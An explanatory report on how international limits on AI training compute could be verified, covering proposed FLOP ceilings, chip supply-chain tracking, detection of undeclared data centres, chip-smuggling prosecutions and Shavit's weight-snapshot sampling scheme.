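# Verifying international limits on the computing power used to train AI

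## What a compute limit is and what a verifier must show

A compute limit is an international rule that caps the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use to train one AI model. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. No treaty contains such a limit yet. Researchers have drafted several since 2023, mostly out of concern that AI much more capable than people could escape human control or unsettle the military balance. Every draft depends on the United States and China each being able to check whether the other is staying under the limit, without taking its word for it. Specialists call the party that shows its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier, and under a treaty each state is both.

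### Training, chips and FLOP

A current AI model is a list of hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions, called weights. During training, a program gives the model a batch of data (mostly text), measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next batch. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part.

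FLOP is an amount, while FLOP per second is a speed. The usual yardstick for speed is the H100, a chip from the American company NVIDIA that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Hardware that computes as fast as one H100 counts as one H100-equivalent. So:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds × 10^15 × share of top speed reached

Chips rarely reach their top speed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assume that chips run at half their top speed when they estimate training costs. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 23,000 H100-days, or a little over three weeks on 1,000 H100s and nearly eight months on 100. Even a small group of chips can reach any compute limit if it runs for long enough, so a verifier can't tell from the number of chips alone whether someone has broken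 the limit.

Training also needs data and algorithms, the code that turns data into a model. Limits on data or algorithms would be nearly impossible to check, because anyone can copy a file and hide the copy. Compute sits in physical objects that someone has to build, house, power and cool, which is why Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, regard it as the easiest of the three to control verifiably. Chip production also depends on a few firms. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used in advanced chipmaking. A Verifier with access to those firms' records would start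 with a fair idea of how many chips exist. It could still miss some compute, because the best consumer graphics cards come close to AI chips in performance, as Harack and colleagues point out, and a state might build a secret factory.

### How high to set the ceiling

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only four give a numerical ceiling on compute. These come from Scher and colleagues; Al Ramiah and colleagues, who proposed a global "pause button" for compute in 2025; Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path* (2025); and Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). The ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. The last column below applies the half-speed arithmetic to each.

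| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | H100-equivalents that reach the ban in about eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 100 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | 1,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 100,000 |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 100,000 |

The lowest ceiling would have prohibited training some models that people already use. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They deliberately set the ceiling low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce dangerous abilities, and they think setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would allow a training run 200 times the size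 of gpt-oss-120B's.

Each tenfold reduction in the limit changes what a verifier must look for. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw around 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of that size, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, whereas a hundred fit inside a 12-metre container with no distinctive exterior features. Each reduction also lets more actors afford a violation. The two proposals with the highest limits also cap processing speed, at 10^19 FLOP per second for Miotti and colleagues and 10^20 for Aguirre. This gives verifiers more time, because a run of 10^27 FLOP takes at least 116 days at 10^20 FLOP per second.

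Any compute limit will become outdated as better algorithms and data let developers get more capability out of the same compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects AI to keep improving even under a limit set below current practice. *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate, or raise it if developers can guarantee safety. A verification system built for a limit of 10^27 might therefore have to verify one of 10^26 or 10^25 within a few years, so it would be wise to design it for lower limits too.

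### Two claims, one of them negative

To show that it is keeping to a compute limit, a state must establish that it uses its declared compute (the chips and workloads it has reported) in the way it says, and that it has no significant undeclared compute.

The first claim concerns known buildings that inspectors can visit, but it is still hard to verify. Harack and colleagues warn that someone with plenty of data on how hardware is running will struggle to classify the work reliably, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. A limit on total FLOP makes verification harder because the total builds up over weeks. The Verifier has to know whether Tuesday's job in one hall continues Monday's job in another, possibly in a different city. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers will learn to spread a training run over distant data centres with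 little loss of efficiency.

The second claim is a negative, which is hard to prove. A state can prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but no demonstration can prove that it has none. Verifiers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They ask states for specific declarations, which can be shown to be false. They look for omissions using satellites, informants and national technical means (the treaty term for a state's own remote sensing). They also count chips, because the supply is finite and each chip that inspectors can account for leaves one fewer that could be in secret use.

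The lower the limit, the larger the share of the world's chips inspectors must account for. Suppose the world held ten million H100-equivalents and inspectors could account for 99 percent of them. The missing 100,000 would need about eight months to reach 10^27 FLOP, which gives other states some time to notice. The same chips could, in theory, pass 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. To leave a cheat with only the hundred chips in the first row of the table, inspectors would have to account for 99.999 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They expect finding hidden capacity to be the first enforcement task to fail as the limit is lowered.

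The Verifier needs to plan for cheating by a state with large resources. A company that wanted to cheat would have to fool its own government, whereas a government can order its companies to keep quiet, close its airspace, build on military land and have its intelligence service falsify the paperwork. Harack and colleagues borrow the concept of a "covert adversary" from cryptography, meaning one that follows the rules only when breaking them would risk getting caught. Let p be the chance of detection, G the gain from an undetected violation and L the loss from getting caught. Such a state cheats when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, that is, when p is below G/(G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the Verifier needs a 90 percent chance. The confidence a treaty requires therefore depends on how much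 the parties think a secret lead in AI is worth, and many people in both capitals think it is worth a great deal.

Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. Nuclear inspectors think in terms of "breakout time", the time a state would need to build a weapon once it decided to. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models the equivalent for a pause in AI development. If the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, a secret programme needs less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, which leaves less time to respond. In one worked example the agreement stays supportable through month 18.9. That figure is specific to the example, but the response time would shrink under any agreement that limits training but not chip production. Open withdrawal raises a similar problem. Finke suggests four months' notice, partly because the fastest frontier data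 centre so far took around four months to build.

### What inspection gives away

Much of the information that would reassure a Verifier is also sensitive. The records that show how large a training run was can include the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. An enemy could use a complete list of chip locations to choose targets for an attack. Some declared chips will be doing military or intelligence work, which no state wants a rival to watch.

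The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blame this conflict for the rarity of arms control in general. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose the apparatus protecting his regime, as Harack and colleagues recount. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. The United States rejected one scheme for verifying compliance because of concerns about proprietary information, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under the convention until defectors revealed it.

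The severity of the conflict depends partly on how much an inspection reveals beyond whether the ceiling was exceeded. If a device could report that and leak nothing else, the conflict would disappear, and much of the technical research on monitoring data centres aims to get close to this. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better technology alone may not bring the parties closer, because progress on one problem can aggravate another. Better AI analysis helps a Verifier spot violations in sparse records, but it also helps the Verifier infer secrets from the same records. If the Prover then hands over less, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

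### Lessons from nuclear safeguards, missile inspections and the test ban

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear facilities. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a similar agency for AI. The IAEA cannot punish violators. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 member states, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. Iran began a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s. An Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002, and inspections then established the violation, as Wasil and colleagues describe. An AI agency could copy the IAEA's routine of declarations, accounting and visits, but it should expect to depend just as heavily on outside tips to find undeclared compute.

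Weapons-grade uranium differs measurably from power-reactor fuel, but a compute agreement would have no such physical difference to rely on. The same H100 chip can train a forbidden model, train a permitted one or answer customers' questions, and all three uses look alike from outside the building. The politics also differ. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves alone the arsenals of five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, the two states a compute limit would most need to bind. Finke adds that states accepted IAEA inspection because they were frightened of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to one. It is not clear that any government is yet that frightened of AI.

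The missile treaties are a better match in that two rivals inspected each other directly. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of missiles, and the United States set up an agency the next year to carry out the inspections. START I, which cut long-range arsenals from 1994, allowed routine and short-notice visits, and both sides agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. Foreign inspectors watched certain plants around the clock and checked every vehicle and container big enough to hold a banned item. Secretary of State George Shultz testified about the INF Treaty in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but argued that the treaty's successive layers of checks were good enough.

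Layered checks would suit AI well, and so might permanent monitoring at the gates of chip factories and data centres, but chips are easier to hide than missiles because they fit in a rucksack. More importantly, any INF missile found after the deadline was itself a violation, whereas inspectors who find a chip must still learn what it has been computing. Inspections can also stop. Russia halted them under New START, the successor treaty, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would respect the numerical limits anyway. A compute limit would be harder to maintain without inspections, since Harack and colleagues conclude that a state cannot reliably check rules on AI from outside using only its own intelligence gathering.

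The test-ban talks of 1963 failed over a problem that an AI agreement would almost certainly face. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, and every visit was also a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley stresses that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than findings from seismology. The negotiators also disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never settled on a number. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

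Negotiations over an AI compute limit could go the same way. Power readings or satellite images would flag some suspicious sites, and if the parties couldn't agree on how many of them inspectors may enter, they might settle for a treaty that covers only very large data centres. An AI verifier would have more time to catch a violation in progress, because a large training run usually takes weeks or months, while an explosion is over at once. But the violation would be harder to recognise, because a forbidden training run gives off the same heat as any busy data centre, whereas an underground test shakes the ground in a way that other states can record.

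Daley also doubts that the strategic bargain carries over. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity, with each side accepting that the other could destroy it. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring. Daley therefore considers a more modest deal, in which the two states declare large runs in advance and let each other monitor them, with no cap on size. A Verifier would still have to establish both claims, with declared runs in place of permitted ones.

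### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government had publicly accepted a compute limit by the start of December 2026. The United States and China have agreed to much less. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI to meet in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)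 noted that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke against global regulation of AI and Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that does not specify what the guardrails are. None of these commitments limits the size of a training run.

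Chips have also become a point of conflict. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said China was ordering few of the NVIDIA H200s it may still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply chain, which he thought was many years behind. If China succeeds, a Verifier will also have to count the chips made by a second industry, whose records China will hold.

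Experts from the two countries are at least working on the subject together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out ways to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that another country could check, but cautioned that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for an agreement like theirs did not yet exist, and nothing the two governments have announced since suggests that this has changed. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

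## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared data centres

A state that wanted to train a forbidden model in secret could divert newly made chips or use chips it already had. The Verifier has to follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre and search for existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten treat these as separate problems and add a third, making sure nobody uses the monitored chips for a forbidden run. New chips are easier to track because so few factories can make them.

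### Following new chips from the factory

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours a long halt to frontier AI, drafted a treaty text that sets out how tracking could work. Monitoring would start at the factories that make the processors and the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would follow the parts through packaging (the step that joins them into one chip), testing and server assembly until the chips reached a declared data centre. Each state would submit a register of its chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, since an owner could otherwise falsely report chips as broken and keep using them. Any factory that inspectors could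 not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The supply chain is narrow enough to make counting AI chips feasible. A handful of firms make the memory, the processors and the lithography machines. TSMC dominates advanced packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale. Most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process that probably runs in only two or three plants, according to Scher and colleagues. The same plants make phone chips, but inspectors could identify current AI chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. If tracking failed, governments could still halt production at the few plants that make these chips.

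Export controls show how tracking can fail after chips leave the factory. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged scheme to get round the rules. *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as if for its own use, and that a shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million went there between late April and mid-May 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. That sum would buy about 16,000 H100s at the 2025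 price that Scher and colleagues give, which is about $500,000 for 16.

Prosecutors also say that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers, which were first shown to Supermicro's own auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the replicas. One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and Supermicro itself is not a defendant.

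Treaty inspectors could expose dummies like these by switching on a random selection of servers and giving them a test calculation. Counting boxes and reading labels would not be enough. Inspectors would also have to allow for dishonest insiders. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the illegal sale of 130 servers containing advanced NVIDIA chips, and called an NVIDIA manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

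A treaty would have one large advantage over an embargo, because China would have agreed to register its chips and let inspectors see them. But a government that wanted to divert chips could produce much better paperwork than a broker can. Prosecutions also reveal only the schemes that investigators caught. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

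### The chips already in use

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, take their world totals from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The data centres it had located held about three million chips, or 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI was looking for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so the low share doesn't mean anyone is hiding the rest.

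Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China. The others belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of them too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest possible hidden cluster.

This bound is very rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers ownership from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports, and leaves out smuggled chips. The unit is also unclear. Koopmanschap and Barten write of chips, but Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. Its published total in January 2026 was over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so the 20.2 million is probably a later count in the same unit. If so, the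 number of physical chips could be quite different. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Auditing them would reassure China about most of America's chips, but the United States would learn very little about China's.

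The Verifier still needs to search for old chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, since a hundred thousand of them can train the same model whether they make up 1 percent of the world's stock or 0.1 percent. Time does help the Verifier, because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years and, if tracking works, hidden ones will not be replaced.

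### What could give a hidden site away

Satellites are the obvious place to start because a Verifier can use them without anyone's permission. They show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared images show waste heat. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared particularly promising because chips give off heat that is hard to mask, though they accept that an underground site could evade it. Aircraft take sharper pictures from better angles, but a state can close its airspace to them.

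Electricity records offer an independent check. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do cold stores, smelters and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. A Verifier could use power records to list places to visit, but not to tell which of them contain AI chips. Scher and colleagues would be willing to send inspectors to every aluminium smelter. The Verifier would normally need the utility's cooperation to read the grid's records, and a site with its own generators would not appear in them.

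Intercepting communications is of limited use because the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building, and little of it needs to leave. Seismic and acoustic sensors could detect the compressors and fans of an underground site, but someone would have to place them nearby, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm an existing suspicion.

Customs and financial records could also lead a Verifier to an undeclared site. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import far more AI hardware than their declared data centres need, and asking banks to flag unusually large purchases. These records would reveal less about a state that made its own chips.

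People may be the best source of information about undeclared data centres. A large data centre needs builders, cooling technicians, suppliers and AI researchers, any of whom might report it. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million for exposing how Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. A state running a secret programme would try to stop its staff from contacting a foreign inspector, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, which let employees speak without having to seek out the Verifier. Scher and colleagues would also offer whistleblowers asylum. Small sites are also harder to expose this way, because fewer people know about them.

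### The detection floor

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that detection without help from insiders will work down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, and get much worse below that.

Cooling equipment determines the smallest data centre that stands out. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, but its computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 needs only packaged air-conditioning units, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings have.

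The direct evidence for the floor comes from only one piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies sites as data centres or other buildings. The program recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest of those four had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, so the program wasn't tested on data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so the true floor may well be lower, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but say it is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000.

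All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide data centres. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a Verifier cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They say that researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment, so this range is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. It is consistent with the smuggling record, since the $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in about three weeks could have filled a site larger than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

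### Which ceilings the floor can support

A rough calculation shows what the floor means for a compute limit. Suppose 10,000 H100s run at 40 percent of their top speed. In a day they perform:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The table applies that rate to a site at the floor and to one ten times larger. It is only an illustration, since real training runs vary in efficiency.

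| Ceiling (FLOP) | Time for 10,000 H100s | Time for 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 9 to 10 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 9 to 10 months |

A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP looks supportable. A site too small to find would need eight years to exceed it, longer than its chips would be worth running, and even a hidden site of 100,000 H100s would need most of a year, during which someone might reveal it. A ceiling of 10^26 is supportable only if intelligence agencies can rule out the larger hidden sites. At 10^25 or 10^24, a site too small to find could finish before anyone had reason to look for it. The margins are also smaller than the table suggests, because developers can train with less precise 8-bit numbers, which H100s process about twice as fast. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at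 half their top speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days.

A treaty will also need a lower ceiling as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that pace, a ceiling of 10^27 would have to fall in about four years to 10^25, which is too low for the search for hidden sites to verify. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' progress at once.

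Spreading a training run over many sites causes a similar problem. Ten sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents, each with as much cooling as a hotel, have as much compute as one site at the floor. Training across sites has required fast connections, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that methods that work over slower ones will make a given ceiling harder to enforce. More efficient chips also make cheating easier, because the floor is a limit on power and heat. When each chip does more work per watt, a hidden 10-megawatt site can hold more compute.

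### Gathering the chips together

Scher and colleagues want a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which is far too low to verify by outside detection, so they would have each government search its own territory. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to declare it and keep it in a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval, and two years to reach 10^24.

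A government can find things at home that no satellite could, because it can demand sales records, question technicians, buy up old chips and run sting operations against smugglers. This would still take time. The draft gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but under the authors' timetable, they would register clusters of 100 H100s on day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year.

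This approach should work well against companies and private owners. It would be much less effective against a government that sabotages its own search, and the authors concede that consolidation may not give enough assurance in that case. The other side would again have to rely on intelligence, interviews, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification even at 16 H100-equivalents, a size at which they give satellites no role. Their low ceiling therefore depends heavily on someone inside a secret programme being willing and able to speak.

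The draft also restricts research, so that the compute ceiling does not have to be lowered further. The restrictions cover training methods that need much less compute, techniques for training outside monitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number, but some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed.

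With a ceiling this low, the world would give up the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Companies and investors would lose money, inspections might leak secrets, and governments would gain powers over chips and researchers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. A government that thought the risk much smaller would probably prefer a higher ceiling, which would not require searching for half-million-dollar clusters or banning research.

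## Checking training runs by inspecting a sample of chips

Inspectors who know where a state's chips are still have to find out what the chips have been computing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do this without examining every chip or seeing the owner's secrets. Each chip would occasionally record a trace of its work, inspectors would read the traces on a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to account for every trace they find. The Chinchilla in the title is a language model from 2022 that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

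### From a chip's memory to a training record

The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across many chips. Each chip updates its own part after every training step, so a chip in a training run always holds a current piece of the model. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip at random moments and copies that piece to the owner's storage. The copy is called a weight snapshot. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in harmless weights just before it.

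The owner keeps the snapshot, and the firmware records a cryptographic commitment to it, a short code that matches only that snapshot and doesn't reveal its contents. The firmware either stores the code in a part of the chip that nothing else can write to or sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. An inspector who reads the code learns nothing about the model but can demand the matching snapshot, and the owner cannot substitute a different one.

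A snapshot on its own is a long list of numbers, so the owner also keeps a training transcript for each run. The transcript contains the training data in the order they were used, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved during training. The same data and settings lead to almost the same weights each time, so Shavit thinks it would probably be very hard to invent a second transcript that leads to the same snapshot. With a genuine transcript, the Verifier can calculate the run's total FLOP, determine how much of the training was of a particular kind, and test the finished model.

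Inspectors would visit the sampled chips, or the owner could send the servers, with their storage removed, to a neutral site. This might suit a state that does not want foreigners in its data centres. The inspectors would check each chip's serial number, read its codes and look for signs of tampering. The owner would then have to supply a transcript for every snapshot, even one from a student's experiment, because snapshots from tiny and huge runs look alike. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

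### Re-running part of the training

The owner might supply a false transcript. Repeating the whole run would expose it, but would cost as much compute as the original. Hengrui Jia and colleagues had devised a cheaper test in 2021, called proof-of-learning, to help developers prove that a disputed model was theirs. The Verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W_i and W_(i+k), which are k training steps apart. It starts from W_i, repeats those k steps with the recorded data, and gets its own version of the later checkpoint, W′_(i+k). The segment passes if

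‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small tolerance.

The test needs a tolerance because even an honest owner cannot reproduce a run exactly. Chips round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order they add numbers in, which varies between runs. The differences grow with every step. Re-running short segments keeps them small, but any tolerance also makes forgery somewhat easier. Different types of chip may add further differences, so Shavit suggests a separate checking cluster for each type. Owners would also have to record every source of randomness in their training, which he calls a nontrivial technical challenge.

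The transcript contains the company's most valuable secrets, so the Verifier never sees it. The owner first hands over only commitments to the transcript, then later loads the real data into a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection or permanent storage. The cluster confirms that the data match the commitments, re-runs the chosen segments and reports a pass or a fail. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could in principle replace the cluster, but Shavit judged them too inefficient for training models with billions of weights.

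A more serious weakness of proof-of-learning is that proofs can be forged. By 2023 other researchers had published ways to fool the original version, and a treaty would face better-equipped forgers. Somebody who falsely claims to have trained another developer's model has never seen the real training transcript, and has little reason to use more computing time on a forgery than the training itself took. A state that has broken a treaty has the real transcript, and might be willing to use twice as much computing time to disguise it. Shavit calls the test a treaty needs "proof-of-training-transcript". Checking a transcript should take little computing time, while a forgery should take at least some large amount, F, to have more than a tiny chance of passing. He had no method with a proven F, so the whole design depends on somebody finding one or on heuristic checks being good enough.

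Three measures would make forgery harder. The rules could require every run to start from random weights produced by a known generator, so that an owner cannot report one long run as several short ones. They could also require owners to commit to their data and settings before training begins, when owners cannot know which weights a snapshot will capture. Finally, the Verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does.

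Committing to the data in advance does not work well for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because those attempts do not exist until training is under way. Shavit mentions this problem in a single sentence, but it matters much more now that reinforcement learning is a standard second stage in training leading models.

### How many chips to inspect

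Inspectors only need to find one chip with an incriminating snapshot, or one that somebody has tampered with. Shavit calculates the number of inspections as follows:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm/T)

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the desired probability of catching the run.
- H is the compute limit in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
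- T is the length of the training run in days.
- C is the number of chips the Prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day.
- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days.

A run of H FLOP that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part in it with probability H/(aTC). A chip that took part holds at least one snapshot of the run with probability 1 − e^(−f·Tm). A single inspection detects the run with probability q, the product of these two probabilities. All s inspections miss it with probability (1 − q)^s, and setting this equal to 1 − p gives the main part of the formula. When the run lasts longer than one period, the factor Tm/T spreads the inspections over several periods.

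The formula guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, twice the legal limit. A snapshot from the first H FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped at the limit, so only later snapshots are evidence of one. To be sure of catching every run above 10^26 FLOP, a treaty would have to set its legal limit at half that, which roughly doubles the number of inspections. Shavit thinks smaller violations may not matter much, since models improve slowly as compute increases.

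In one of Shavit's examples, a Prover with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a larger version of Chinchilla, with H = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average (f = 0.1), and the Verifier wants a 90 percent chance of detection. At full speed an H100 performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 percent of the total. About 95 percent of those will hold a snapshot, which makes q about 0.036. The formula gives 62 inspections a month, or about 758 a year. His table lists 771 a year, which matches the result from the approximation log(1 − x) ≈ −x. Either way, inspectors would need to examine fewer than 1 percent of the chips each year.

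The Prover gains little by changing the pace of the training run. If it uses fewer chips for longer, each chip can be sampled in more rounds of inspection, and Shavit finds that even a run 100 times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection.

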